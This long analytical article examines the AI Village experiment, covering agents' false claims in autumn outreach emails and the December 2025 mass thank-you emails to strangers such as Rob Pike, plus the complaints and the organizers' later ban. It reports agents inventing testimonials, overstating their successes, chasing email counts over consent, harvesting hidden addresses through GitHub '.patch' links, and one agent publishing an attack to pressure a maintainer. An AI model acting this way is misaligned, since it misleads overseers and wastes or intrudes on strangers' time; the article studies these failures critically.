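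However, the absence of a written plan is weak evidence of innocence, because a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influences what it does next. The big review was also based on summaries, which could have left out a passing admission.

Tekofsky's explanation is "doublethink", meaning that the agents held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. It fits well with Opus 4.1's memory, which contained both the refusal and the social proof. But doublethink explains only how "validated" survived next to "declined", not new details like the global deployment, which appeared in neither note. It also explains little about the game, where the agents had no false report from a colleague to believe.

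Perhaps repetition itself caused much of the exaggeration. Tekofsky compares it to a game of telephone, played both between agents and between an agent and its own past self. If an agent remembers the claim in its last email and exaggerates it slightly in the next, it can get from "reviewed" to "deploying globally" without deciding to deceive anyone. The delay of five to ten emails in the game campaign is consistent with this, but also with an agent running out of true selling points and inventing others. Clearing the agents' memory between emails would help to separate these explanations, but the organizers were running a live project and did not test this.

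Confusion alone does not easily explain the errors, because every false claim in Tekofsky's examples makes the screener or the game look better. Confusion should occasionally produce an email that undersells the product, for instance by reporting that several charities had rejected it when only one had. Tekofsky chose the examples, so she may have left such errors out. She calls the claims self-serving falsehoods because they all favor the product, in cases where the models "should seemingly know better".

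The agents also exaggerated when they had no outsider to persuade. While testing itself on the agents' own benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots, though it had no robot and had not run a test. Opus 4.1 announced that it was winning at Mahjong when it had not matched any pieces. This suggests that the exaggerations in the agents' emails more likely came from a general habit of overstating success than from a scheme aimed at charities and journalists.

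Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* offers another explanation, that a model that invents a fact is giving its best guess while knowing that the guess is probably wrong, like a student bluffing in an exam. The essay cites experiments in which researchers looked inside models that were making things up and saw activity associated with deception. The invented email addresses fit this explanation, since "wellness@" is a good guess for a hospital. The Heifer emails fit it less well, because Opus 4.1 had the correct answer in its memory and did not need to guess. The Village's records cannot show whether similar activity occurred inside its models.

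Some researchers avoid the question of intent by defining deception through behavior. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, counts a system as deceptive when it causes others to hold false beliefs that benefit the system. The Heifer emails clearly encouraged such beliefs, but they meet this definition only if someone believed them, and there is no sign that anyone did. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) requires less. In one of its cases, an agent fails to download a medical record, makes up plausible patient data and then bases a recommendation on it without mentioning the failure. The paper classes this as severe deception without looking for an admission of intent. The testimonials for Connections Daily would probably qualify too, since the agent presented invented material as real and hid the fact that it had no real testimonials.

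Commenters disagree about whether the agents' untrue statements were lies. Under *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, one complains that LessWrong's readers are too quick to call an untrue statement a lie, and another cites Tekofsky's article as a reason to think the truth is somewhere in between. On the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, a commenter who writes about the Village as "we" lists the behavior as "lying".

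The distinction made little difference to the recipients, and Willison later objected to the lack of human review, not to the errors. The organizers published their findings on 21 November but allowed the agents to write to strangers for another five weeks, a delay that Binksmith later regretted.

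## The thank-you emails of December 2025

The agents sent their next mass mailing to thank people rather than to promote anything. On 22 December 2025, Binksmith asked them to do random acts of kindness for Christmas week, and over the next four days they sent well over a hundred thank-you emails, mostly to strangers. They kept careful records of the emails, but by Christmas Day only one recipient had clearly told them that the thanks were welcome.

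### What the organizers asked for

AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces Binksmith's kickoff message in full. Binksmith asked the agents to do as many kind acts as possible by the end of the week, the more wonderful the better. The acts should benefit a variety of humans, and each would count only once the agents had confirmation that the person appreciated it. Binksmith also reminded the agents that there were ten of them and strongly recommended trying many different things in parallel. If several agents were working on the same attempt, the others should advise them to split up.

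The message does not mention email, but the rule favored acts that involved contact with people, because the agents could not get confirmation without hearing from someone. An agent that fixed a bug in free software without contacting anyone would still have needed to hear from the maintainer.

The full instruction for the goal included a test of whether an act was welcome, which the agents stopped applying. Press accounts usually shortened the goal to its title, so readers could easily assume that the agents had clumsily interpreted a vague instruction. Hawking, in the technology site Gizmodo's article *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, gives the title as the goal for 25 December, and Willison also gives only the title.

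### How sending an email became an act of kindness

The agents divided up the work within minutes of the kickoff message. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 would email the maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs on GitHub. Opus 4.5 sent its first email at 19:22 UTC, to Denis Pushkarev, who maintains core-js, a widely used JavaScript library. By the end of the day, Opus 4.5 had thanked 11 developers and Haiku 4.5 had sent 24 emails.

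The agents checked each email with a procedure they called "Law M". Opus 4.5's log of one email, which Willison published, lists four steps:

- The agent has clicked Send.
- Gmail has shown its brief "Message sent" notice.
- The number of messages in the Sent folder has gone up by one.
- The new email appears at the top of that folder with the right time.

This was a sensible precaution after the agents' trouble with Gmail in the spring. Opus 4.5 also had a weakness that Law M guards against. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a profile written by an AI model, describes the "half-finished action" as one of Opus 4.5's trademarks, meaning that it types an email but never clicks Send, or ends the session before checking.

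However, all four checks concern the sender's mailbox. An email can pass them and still bounce a minute later, land in a spam folder or annoy the recipient. Binksmith's condition required evidence from the recipient, but Law M had no step for getting it.

GPT-5.2 went further and told recipients that they did not have to answer. Its email to The Carpentries, a charity that teaches researchers computing skills, had "(no reply needed)" in the subject line and repeated the point at the end. This was considerate towards a busy charity, but GPT-5.2 gave up the confirmation it needed for the email to count. Willison's screenshot shows GPT-5.2 opening the sent message's header to check the recipient's address, in a session labelled "Send Carpentries email (Law-M)".

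### The counts

AI Digest gives figures for some agents on some days. The minimum for Opus 4.5 on Christmas Day comes from the log Willison published.

| Date | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | "Claude Sonnet" | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December | 24 | 11 | no figure | no figure |
| 23 December | 31 | 12 | 14 | no figure |
| 24 December | no figure | no figure | no figure | 118 |
| 25 December | no figure | at least 3 | no figure | 157 |

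The agents made these counts themselves, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as one of the participants, reported them in a summary. Two Sonnet models took part that week, and it is unclear from the summary which of them sent the 14 emails.

It is also unclear whether the totals of 118 and 157 belong to Haiku 4.5 or to the whole group. Both appear next to sentences about Haiku 4.5, so they may be its own. In that case, it went from 55 emails on Tuesday evening to 118 on Wednesday. That increase of 63 in one day seems high, since it is twice as many as on its busiest earlier day and means one email every four minutes if it worked for about four hours. If the totals belong to the whole group, 118 seems too low. Three Claude agents had already sent 92 emails by Tuesday, which leaves only 26 acts for all ten agents on Wednesday and for the other seven on the first two days. Haiku 4.5 alone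 would probably have done about that many on Wednesday.

AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, a profile also written by AI, credits the agent with "over a hundred appreciation emails in kindness week", so Haiku 4.5 could have sent all 157 emails or a large share of them. Adding the figures for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet gives a minimum of a little over 140 emails for the three agents. If Haiku 4.5 sent all 157, the three sent at least 197.

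The summary on AI Digest's site mentions "hundreds" of emails in its opening. An earlier version, quoted in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, also used that word but described the recipients as famous programmers rather than developers and educators. "Hundreds" may be right, but the published counts add up to that only if we take the higher reading of them. Counting the messages in the agents' Sent folders would give a firm answer.

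Not all of the "acts" in the totals were emails to strangers. Tekofsky reports that the agents also answered requests from viewers and gave technical support. One agent announced that it had completed "Phase 1" after thanking all nine of its teammates. The teammates were AI models and the goal was about humans, but it is unclear whether the total includes those thanks.

The figure of 11 emails from Opus 4.5 on 22 December is plausible. The log from Christmas morning lists its emails at 10:14, 10:28 and 10:43 Pacific time, about a quarter of an hour apart. At that pace, 11 emails take about two and a half hours, roughly the time left on 22 December after its first email, assuming the usual four-hour day.

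Opus 4.5's Sent folder held 59 messages after the third email on Christmas Day. Some were probably older, since Opus 4.5 had been in the Village for a month. Unless it had deleted some messages, it had sent at most 59 thank-you emails by then. This is consistent with AI Digest's figures but doesn't confirm them.

By Binksmith's rule, the score was far lower than any of these totals. AI Digest mentions one confirmed positive response by Christmas Day, a warm reply from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, a business that deals with woven chair seats. Blake may have been one of the craft bloggers a Sonnet agent had written to. By 23 December, DeepSeek-V3.2 had also received some replies overnight, including detailed feedback from a man named Isaac Druin, though feedback is not necessarily appreciation. Another reply came from Binksmith, who pointed out a problem with "localhost", which probably means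 that something DeepSeek-V3.2 had made worked only on its own computer. Even if the agents had counted Druin's reply, they would have had only two confirmed acts rather than 157.

### Who received the emails

Many of the recipients were famous in computing:

- Opus 4.5 wrote on Christmas morning to Anders Hejlsberg, who designed the languages C# and TypeScript, to Guido van Rossum, who created Python, and to Rob Pike, a co-creator of Go.
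- Haiku 4.5 wrote on Christmas Eve to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, to Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript, and to Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator.
- Haiku 4.5 wrote on Christmas Day to the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton.

In the log, only the agent's own report and its mailbox confirm the three emails from Opus 4.5. For most of Haiku 4.5's recipients, the evidence is the AI-written summary, which does not establish that the addresses were correct.

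Rich Hickey, one of the recipients, confirms in *Thanks AI!* that he received an email. He quotes the first words of the message, which was about his creation of the programming language Clojure, and the signature "Claude Haiku 4.5", but replaces the text in between with his own unflattering description of it. The summary does not name him, so its list of recipients is incomplete.

Other recipients are less certain. In a discussion of the Pike email on the programming forum Hacker News, a user called wrs reported that Opus 4.5 was preparing a similar message to William Kahan, a pioneer of computer arithmetic. The agent may not have sent it, since it sometimes struggled to send emails. According to AI Digest's profile of Opus 4.5, an email to Rasmus Lerdorf, who created the programming language PHP, took thirteen sessions to send. The profile gives no date for that email, though Lerdorf would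 fit well among that week's recipients.

Another commenter, da_grift_shift, complained that educators, after-school programs and charities were also receiving the emails, and linked to three examples in the replay. The links are timestamped 19:52, 20:26 and 21:20 UTC on 25 December, so the agents were still sending emails at least two and a half hours after the one to Pike.

The agents' original areas began to overlap. By Wednesday, Haiku 4.5 had moved from the AI community to Torvalds and Eich, the creators of Linux and JavaScript, who were closer to Opus 4.5's area. On Thursday morning, Opus 4.5 was considering the two men for its next email, although Haiku 4.5 had reportedly written to both the day before. The log does not show whether they received a second email, but Opus 4.5 seems not to have known about the first.

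### The email to Rob Pike

The email to Pike is the best documented because Willison extracted the relevant entries from the project's public data. These entries are status reports that Opus 4.5 wrote after each of four short sessions at its computer. Their timestamps are in UTC, eight hours ahead of the Pacific time in the agent's mailbox.

- **18:37:38:** Opus 4.5 reports that it has found Pike's address in public code records and typed it into the recipient field. The session has ended before it could write a subject or a message.
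- **18:39:29:** It has confirmed the address and typed a subject line, "Thank You for Go, Plan 9, UTF-8, and Decades of Unix Innovation". The session has ended again. It reminds itself to complete the Law M check, which will take the Sent folder from 58 messages to 59.
- **18:42:26:** It has typed the whole message but not looked at a screenshot to make sure that the text appeared. It has not clicked Send.
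- **18:43:34:** It declares "Act #3 COMPLETE". Gmail has shown its notice, the Sent folder has gone from 58 to 59, and the email is at the top with the time 10:43 AM.

The first and last reports are just under six minutes apart. The search for the address came earlier, in the roughly nine minutes after the email to van Rossum. In the last report, Opus 4.5 lists its three emails of the day in a table with columns for the recipient, address and time sent, but none for replies. Opus 4.5 then starts looking for a fourth person to thank.

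None of the four reports mentions whether Pike would want the email. This is weak evidence about the agent's reasoning, because a status report would not usually include this. Opus 4.5 did call the act complete as soon as it had checked its own mailbox, which shows what it regarded as finished.

The email briefly reviews Pike's career and contains no request. It expresses "deep gratitude for your extraordinary contributions to computing" and credits him with co-creating Go. It then discusses Plan 9, an experimental operating system, and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text in most of the world's writing systems. It also covers his text editors and his books with Brian Kernighan, and ends by saying that the best solutions often come from removing complexity.

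The email to Pike was better than the autumn emails in one respect, because it contained no invented users or endorsements. The agents had no product to sell, and Pike's achievements are easy to look up. But the email contained nothing Pike did not already know. One commenter on Hacker News compared the messages to the first paragraphs of the recipients' Wikipedia articles. A human admirer might write much the same note, and the recipient would value it because someone had made the effort to write it.

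The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", and the signature read "Claude Opus 4.5" with "AI Village" beneath it. This correctly identified the model that wrote the text, but not Sage, the organization responsible for sending it. Willison calls the name a bad design choice because he had seen people blame Anthropic, which makes Claude but had no part in running the experiment. The link in the signature led to the right place, but it came after the sender's name and the whole message.

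Pike's mail program showed the email arriving at 5:43 AM. This matches 18:43 UTC in a time zone 11 hours ahead, such as Sydney's in summer, where it was already 26 December. If Pike was in that time zone, the email, which began "On this Christmas Day", reached him the day after Christmas, and Hawking's account of him waking up to it on Christmas Day is slightly wrong.

Opus 4.5 probably found complaints about such emails from the programmer Dan Abramov and from van Rossum on the morning of 26 December, after it had written to Pike. AI Digest's summary gives the time as 18:10 UTC on Christmas Day, before the email to Pike, which would mean that Opus 4.5 already knew such emails were unwelcome. That date is probably wrong. The log shows that Opus 4.5 emailed van Rossum at 18:28 on Christmas Day, so he could not have complained about that email at 18:10. In the summary, an agent also comments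 that the two complaints validate Binksmith's "new policy", which he announced on 26 December.

### Why the agents sent so many

The kickoff message's goal of as many acts as possible can explain only part of the email volume, because under the same message unconfirmed acts didn't count. An agent following it exactly would have noticed on Tuesday that dozens of emails had counted for almost nothing, and might have tried something else.

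The agents probably switched to counting emails because they could send an email by themselves, while a confirmation depended on a stranger who might take days to answer, especially over Christmas. The scaffold kept prompting each model for its next action, and emailing another person was always an option. The request for a variety of people may also have contributed to the switch, since it gave the agents a reason to find someone new rather than do more for someone who had already replied.

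An agent could also have remembered the rule and still ended up with a mass mailing, since wanting more confirmations is a good reason to send more emails if very few recipients reply. This explanation does not fit GPT-5.2's email, which discouraged a reply, or Opus 4.5's table, which had no place to record one.

The agents behaved similarly under other goals, which suggests that the wording of this one was not the main problem. According to AI Digest's profile, Opus 4.5 "converts any goal into a countable pipeline". When the organizers later let it choose its own goal, it began with poetry and ended up producing hundreds of thousands of text fragments a day. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes the same tendency in that agent, which once noticed it was pursuing Substack subscribers when its assigned goal was Twitter followers. Haiku 4.5's profile describes high output as a constant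 temptation for that agent.

An AI wrote these profiles, and the kindness week could have helped form the habit, because the agents carried their records of it into later goals. Still, the pattern appears in several agents and in goals where nobody asked for large numbers. A more careful kickoff message would probably have reduced the mailing but not removed the tendency behind it.

Email was also the easiest way to reach people. The agents had accounts in their own names, each additional message took little effort, and they no longer faced the login checks and bans that had kept them off Reddit. In the autumn, most of their emails had gone to invented addresses. By Christmas, Opus 4.5 was looking up real ones, so its messages were much more likely to reach someone. Strangers had now lost most of the protection that the agents' lack of skill had given them in the spring.

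Working in parallel increased the total number of emails. The agents followed the advice to split up, but several of them divided the recipients among themselves and then did the same thing for each group. Opus 4.5's dozen emails a day would have looked fairly modest on their own, but Haiku 4.5 sent more than a hundred in the week, so one agent was enough to produce a mass mailing. The parallel work explains the duplication and the wide range of recipients better than it explains the volume. Working in parallel also did not obviously achieve more. In the few experiments where a single agent pursued a Village goal alone, Tekofsky found it typically about as effective as the whole group.

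According to AI Digest's summary, the agents also treated silence as a good sign and took Blake's reply as proof that the approach worked. The summary does not quote the reasoning behind either claim, so both rest on an AI model's reading of the transcripts. The agents' actions are consistent with that reading. After a first day with hardly any replies, Haiku 4.5 sent more emails on the second day than on the first, and Opus 4.5 sent one more. Under the kickoff rule, silence meant that an act did not count. Silence after an unrequested email is also poor evidence of anything, since the recipient may be away or may have deleted it.

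Finally, no human had to read an email before an agent sent it. Tekofsky says explicitly that no human prompted the mailing, and nothing in Willison's log suggests otherwise. Willison considers the lack of review the central fault, and the other causes support this view. Tekofsky accepts that the organizers could have foreseen such an episode, though not its severity or form. The autumn mailings were a warning, and anyone reading the first day's output in December would have seen dozens of similar notes to strangers and hardly any replies.

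It is not clear when the organizers noticed the thank-you emails. Binksmith had replied to DeepSeek-V3.2 by 23 December, during the mailing, but his reply was about a technical fault and does not show that he had seen the emails. The agents' screens were public all week. Binksmith told the agents to stop on 26 December, after Pike had posted a screenshot of the email he had received.

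## The complaints and the organizers' answer

At least four people who received the thank-you emails objected to them. Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum replied to the agent, while Rob Pike and Rich Hickey complained in public. Simon Willison, who had not received an email, then argued more generally against the experiment, and Binksmith answered him on Twitter the same day.

### What the recipients wrote

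Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a few obscene lines addressed to "you people". He accused them of ravaging the planet, spending trillions on "toxic, unrecyclable equipment" and "blowing up society", all while taking the time to have their "vile machines" thank him for "striving for simpler software". He wrote that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry.

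Most of Pike's complaint is about the AI industry. Sage does not build data centers, and the Village's costs are tiny next to the sums Pike had in mind. His remark about simpler software does concern the email, which praised him for removing complexity but came from one of the most complex computing systems ever built. Under suralind's comment on Hacker News, one user argued that Pike was upset about AI itself, not about being thanked. That seems right, and if so, a better email would not have satisfied him.

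Some commenters called Pike a hypocrite because he had worked at Google for years or because he might eat beef and travel by plane. Those charges may be relevant to his views on energy use, but they don't justify an AI sending email to someone who detests AI.

Hickey's open letter has a similar target, the sellers of AI. He asks whether he should thank them for pirating creative work, destroying education, raising electricity prices and eliminating the entry-level jobs in which people gain experience. He waits until near the end to describe the worry that the email itself raised. He expects agents to flood the channels that people still use to reach one another, so that everyone will have to doubt and filter any message from a person who is not in the same room. This worry is a more serious problem for the Village than the rest of the letter, because even someone who likes AI could share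 it.

Abramov asked Opus 4.5 to tell the entire village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and to confirm that it had done so. Van Rossum replied, "Stop." Both quotations come from the AI-written summary on AI Digest's site. Abramov was wise to ask for confirmation, since the agents often leave incoming mail unread. Opus 4.5 did find his message, and the group discussed it.

Against these four objections, the agents had one clearly warm reply, from the chair caner Laurie Blake. They had sent at least 140 emails, so nobody knows what most recipients thought. The famous programmers may have been an unusually bad choice of recipients, because they already know that people admire their work and they have large audiences to complain to. A small craft business probably gets less fan mail. Tekofsky's later statement that "some humans" experienced the emails as spam is accurate but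 understated.

The recipients used "spam" in its everyday sense of automated mail that nobody asked for. The main US anti-spam law applies to commercial email, so it hardly applies to a thank-you note that doesn't advertise anything.

### Willison's argument

Willison sympathized with Pike. He thought that thank-you notes from AI systems cannot feel meaningful, and recalled the backlash against a Google advertisement in which Gemini helped a child write to their hero. His argument does not depend on disliking AI. He had used an AI coding agent to search the Village's logs and found the project interesting as a test of how models handle abstract goals, but he objected when it began wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it.

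He also thought the organizers had drawn the wrong lesson from the autumn emails. Tekofsky's November article focused on the falsehoods in them, and its first version added that the agents had "luckily" invented most of the addresses. Willison replied that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real fault was letting them send unsolicited email to strangers without human review. By this standard, Opus 4.5's accurate email to Pike was as wrong as the emails with false claims about Heifer International.

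That goes a little too far. A charity that believed Heifer was deploying the benefits screener worldwide might have spent days looking into it, whereas Pike could delete his email in seconds. Still, Willison is right that accuracy would not have made the messages welcome, and a human reviewer could have caught both the false messages and those that were merely unwelcome. The organizers have since removed Tekofsky's "luckily" from the passage about the invented addresses and added a note that the agents have instructions not to send unsolicited emails.

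Willison thinks the decision to contact a stranger and take up their time has to remain "a uniquely human decision, driven by human judgement", partly because he claims AI agents can never have true agency. Many people would dispute that claim, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. A person who writes to Pike can ask whether Pike would want the message, and has to take the blame if he doesn't. Nobody at Sage had asked whether Pike would want a message from an agent.

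The Village's defenders cited the same absence of a human as an excuse. On Hacker News, a user called habryka said that the email had "basically zero human involvement" and that nobody was using a language model for personal gain. The commenter said the agents seemed like "weird alien children" setting up their own society. Another user said nobody at the project had meant to spam anyone. A user called account42 replied that whoever runs a program that can send email is responsible for what it sends.

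This answer seems correct to me as a matter of ordinary responsibility, though good intentions do make the case less bad than marketing spam.

Despite these intentions, some readers also blamed Anthropic, because the sender was named Claude, after its model. One commenter correctly replied that the email came from Claude but not from Anthropic, though this would not tell a recipient where to complain.

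Willison has since applied the same standard to other projects. In May 2026, on the page *111 posts tagged "ai-agents"*, he objected to a Stockholm café whose AI manager had sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen and sent suppliers many "EMERGENCY" emails to correct its own orders. He called it unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people" and wanted human operators involved in any outbound action that affects others.

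### Binksmith's reply

Binksmith conceded part of the criticism. He said the organizers hadn't "really grappled with" the behavior because the agents had not emailed many people until recently. This is fair if he meant emails that were delivered, but the organizers already knew that the agents had tried to send about 300 in the autumn.

Binksmith's main defense was that agents need real accounts for people to observe how well they run a shop or organize an event. Hawking also quotes him as calling it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. Hawking is scornful, and compares the $1,984 the agents had raised for charity with the enormous cost of training the models. That comparison is unfair to Sage, which trains no models and runs the Village to learn about agents.

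Even so, the defense does not answer Willison's objection. A person can review an agent's outgoing mail before it is sent, even if the agent has its own Google account. On 23 December, three Claude agents reported 57 emails between them, which one organizer could have read in about an hour. With review, the organizers would not have learned how people react to the emails they blocked. But they would still have seen whom each agent chose to contact, what it wrote and whether it tried to send it, which are the tendencies Binksmith wanted to observe.

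The case for live email is also stronger for some goals than for others. A shop needs customers, and some of the people who hear about it may welcome the offer. The thank-you emails were a much smaller test of the agents. By the second day, the organizers could already have seen that the agents were able to find addresses, write polite notes and send them in large numbers.

Binksmith added that people had reacted more negatively than the organizers would have predicted. There is no reason to doubt this, although the response to Google's advertisement was a sign that people might react badly. In June 2026, Binksmith wrote that agents often overestimate the value of their outreach to recipients or don't consider it at all, a mistake the organizers had made in a milder form in December.

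### How much time the emails took

Binksmith thought that the time wasted would be "pretty minimal", which is a fair estimate if only reading time is counted. The email to Pike was about 200 words long, including the notice at the end, and took roughly a minute to read. If the three Claude agents sent between 140 and 200 emails of that length and people read every one, the recipients lost two to three and a half hours in total, though many probably stopped after a line or two.

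This leaves out the time people spent being angry, writing complaints and working out who had sent the message. It also treats the Village as the only sender. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp increase in emails that seem to come from a single instruction to find 500 people and write each a customized promotion. This is one writer's impression of his own inbox, but Hickey had predicted this development. Well-known people are on many senders' lists, so even if each email is a trivial burden, the total can still add up for them.

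The Village itself could have become a much larger source of email. Opus 4.5 took about 15 minutes per email on Christmas morning. At that pace, the agents in the main group, which reached 216 agent-hours per weekday in August 2026, could have sent more than 800 emails a day if they did nothing else and no rule prevented it.

A commenter on Hacker News, hijodelsol, objected that someone who hands a thank-you note to a machine evidently thinks it is not worth their own time, but expects the recipient to spend time reading it. The imbalance was smaller in money than it looks, since an hour of one agent's work cost very roughly $8 at the project's June 2026 rates, so an email that took 15 minutes cost Sage about $2. But the objection was about attention, and no person at Sage had given the email any. suralind compared the email to an employer announcing raises to workers individually when some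 came to only about 50 cents a month, a gesture so small that it can be more insulting than none.

Willison does not claim that the Village's emails did great harm. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, apparently to pressure him into accepting it, and Willison considered this significantly worse than the emails. In May he described the message to Pike as "just an unwanted email". His objection therefore depends on the principle that an experimenter should not take up even a little of strangers' time without asking.

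### Whether the recipients should have consented

The Hacker News user benatkin thought the email was nice enough and that the Village was a decent attempt to explore what agents do with resources. Another user, dragonwriter, answered that legitimate research would not directly affect real people without their consent. A third found it absurd to talk this way about a thank-you email and said they had received more meaningless ones from relatives.

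The effect on any one recipient was slight, but the recipients were involved in the study of AI models. Under Binksmith's kickoff message, an act of kindness counted only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it, so the score depended on how strangers felt about being contacted. Unlike the participants in the agents' own experiment in September, who had agreed to take part, the people who received thank-you emails had no chance to agree or refuse.

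A strict consent rule would be awkward to follow, because an experimenter would have to send Pike an unsolicited message to ask his permission. Sage could instead have looked for volunteers among its thousands of subscribers, but they would have been friendlier than the general public, so the results would have been less informative about how agents treat strangers. For a week of kind acts, that would have been a real but modest loss.

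Willison's demand for human review is easier to meet than dragonwriter's, since people write to strangers without permission all the time. Binksmith could have met it by reading and approving the email to Pike, but that would not have satisfied dragonwriter. In his May 2026 post, Willison moves closer to dragonwriter's stricter view, complaining about wasting the time of people "who have not opted into the experiment".

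How Opus 4.5 found the address is a separate problem. It added ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which displays the author's email address. AI Digest reports that the agent had discovered on Christmas Eve that this works even for people whose profiles hide their address. According to dragonwriter, this would be "scummy behavior" even from a human. The address was technically public, and Pike may not have been trying to hide it. But anyone who removes an address from their profile has made it fairly clear that they do not want strangers to use it, and the agent treated the trick purely as a useful technique.

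The project's openness makes up for some of this. Willison could reconstruct the email's history only because Sage publishes its agents' activity, and many companies would have kept an embarrassing record private. But publication helps outsiders judge the organizers only after an email has been sent, when the recipient can no longer refuse it. It can also harm the recipient further. Willison had to black out Pike's address before reprinting the logs, because the agent had written it into status reports that anyone could download. Abramov and van Rossum complained privately by email, and their words now appear on the project's website.

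### What a notice can change

The email to Pike was openly from an AI system, which removed one common reason for resenting such mail. Willison (2026) quotes the investor Paul Graham, who writes that he has never knowingly finished reading an email "signed by a human but written by AI", because it feels like being lied to. Sloan likewise calls the customized promotions he receives fundamentally dishonest. Haiku 4.5 had reportedly written to Graham on Christmas Eve, but that email was not signed as if a person had written it.

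Disclosing that the email to Pike came from an AI did not make it welcome, and may have made him angrier, since he was objecting to being thanked by a machine. That is not a reason to hide that the sender is an AI. The disclosure would be more useful in the subject line, where recipients could use it to delete the email unread or filter it automatically. Opus 4.5 listed Pike's achievements in the subject line and put the disclosure at the end of the email.

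GPT-5.2's "no reply needed" meant that the recipient didn't have to answer the email, but they still had to read it. It may also have discouraged complaints that could have helped the organizers learn that the emails were unwelcome. Contact details for a responsible person at Sage and an offer to send nothing further would have been more useful, although the recipient would still have received one unwanted email.

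Programmers who run mailing lists also have to decide which uses of AI to accept. The blog post *openclaw is spam like any other automated email* (2026), named after a popular AI assistant that people run on their own computers, accepts AI help with research and writing if the writer understands the finished text and keeps it concise. It adds that email is still a human relationship. The thank-you emails would fail this test even if they were clearly labeled as AI-written, because no person wrote them or, as one Hacker News commenter pointed out, even decided to thank Pike.

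## From a ban on unsolicited contact to approval of each message

Binksmith banned unsolicited email on 26 December 2025, the day after the email to Pike, and extended the ban to GitHub within the hour. In April 2026 the organizers replaced the ban with a procedure for asking permission. Both rules are instructions, so they work only if the agents obey them.

### The order of events on 25 and 26 December

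The replay data Willison extracted gives exact times for the emails to van Rossum and Pike. Pike's screenshot gives a rough time for his complaint. His mail program showed the email as four hours old, so he took the screenshot between about 22:43 and 23:43 UTC on Christmas Day. The times for 26 December come from AI Digest's AI-written summary and are less certain.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
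|---|---|---|
| 25 December, 18:28 | Opus 4.5 emails van Rossum | Willison |
| 25 December, 18:43 | Opus 4.5 emails Pike | Willison |
| 25 December, about 23:00 | Pike takes his screenshot | worked out from Willison |
| 26 December, 18:00 | Binksmith bans unsolicited email | AI Digest |
| 26 December, 18:10 | Opus 4.5 finds the complaints from Abramov and van Rossum | AI Digest, date corrected |
| 26 December, 18:37 | Binksmith adds GitHub to the ban | AI Digest |
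| 26 December, 20:59 | The agents ask Binksmith to approve an opt-in form | AI Digest, if its 12:59 PM is Pacific time |

The table uses the summary's time for the two complaints but dates them one day later, because the summary's date is wrong. If this timing is right, Opus 4.5 found the complaints ten minutes after the ban.

If so, the complaints in the agents' own inbox did not prompt the ban. In his reply to Willison, Binksmith mentions Pike's bad experience and other people's negative reaction. The agents had probably finished for the day when Pike took his screenshot, so the organizers had until the next session to respond. The rule was in place when that session began.

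Binksmith gave the instruction in both the agents' prompt and a chat message. An agent could lose the chat message when it next consolidated its memory, but it sees the prompt on every turn. It is unclear whether the GitHub restriction also went into the prompt that day.

The agents reacted to the email ban by preparing contributions to open-source projects. This obeyed the rule as stated, but a maintainer may need much longer to review a code change than to read a thank-you note. Binksmith ruled this out too, 37 minutes after the email ban, by restricting GitHub comments and pull requests, which are proposed changes to someone else's code.

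The restriction presumably applied only to outside projects. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026) describes the agents still proposing and merging changes to the Village's own code all day in February 2026.

Binksmith conceded that the organizers "probably should have made this prompt change sooner", at the point when the agents began emailing organizations during the poverty goal on 28 October, 59 days before the ban. A ban then would have prohibited most of the charity campaign, all the emails about the word game and the thank-you emails.

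The delay fits a pattern in Tekofsky's review of 2025. She lists several times when the organizers found a problem during a goal and then changed the agents' guidance or environment. Examples include the agents' September experiment, where the organizers stepped in over misleading information for participants, and a chess tournament in which only agents using a chess program achieved checkmate. The list also includes the charity emails, but the rule against such emails came only after the next two mailings.

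### The guide and the opt-in form

According to AI Digest, the agents stopped their campaigns at once and acknowledged that they had been maximizing a number. Two minutes after the GitHub restriction, several of them were writing a document called "Pull-Based, Consent-Centric Kindness: A Field Guide for AI Village". "Pull-based" means the person who wants help asks for it. GPT-5.1 summed up the principle as "Kindness without the option to say 'no thanks' is just pressure with a smile." The guide had technical appendices and a decision tree for judging whether a kind act was a good idea.

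That is a fair diagnosis of the thank-you emails, since nobody could decline one before receiving it. But the agents worked it out after a human told them to stop. They had not applied it four days earlier, when the kickoff message asked them to confirm that each act was welcome. They also write guides readily. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 built an operations handbook of about 16,500 lines in a day. The consent guide is therefore weak evidence that the agents would treat strangers differently once they had a new goal.

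The opt-in form was a more practical response. Atlas Goldberg, who had contacted Opus 4.5 to ask for an interview, suggested a site where people could request help. The agents built a web form with consent boxes, a limit on how many requests a visitor could submit, and a safeguard against two submissions overwriting each other. They sent Binksmith a detailed request for approval and kept checking Gmail for his answer while they finished the form. He had not replied by the end of the day, and they left notes for the next session.

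Such a form would have let the agents help people who had asked, and they were still allowed to reply to those people. But the agents could no longer email strangers to tell them about it, so finding people to help would have remained a problem. Asking Binksmith first was still a sensible precaution, and the organizers later required something similar for all contact with strangers.

### Why the rule was an instruction

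Willison at first thought an instruction was a poor solution, because the organizers could have disabled the agents' Google accounts. He changed his mind because an agent could register for free webmail elsewhere unless told not to email people.

This argument shows that an instruction is necessary, but not that a technical block would be useless. Willison says only that "some level of prompting" is needed, and the organizers could have used both an instruction and a block.

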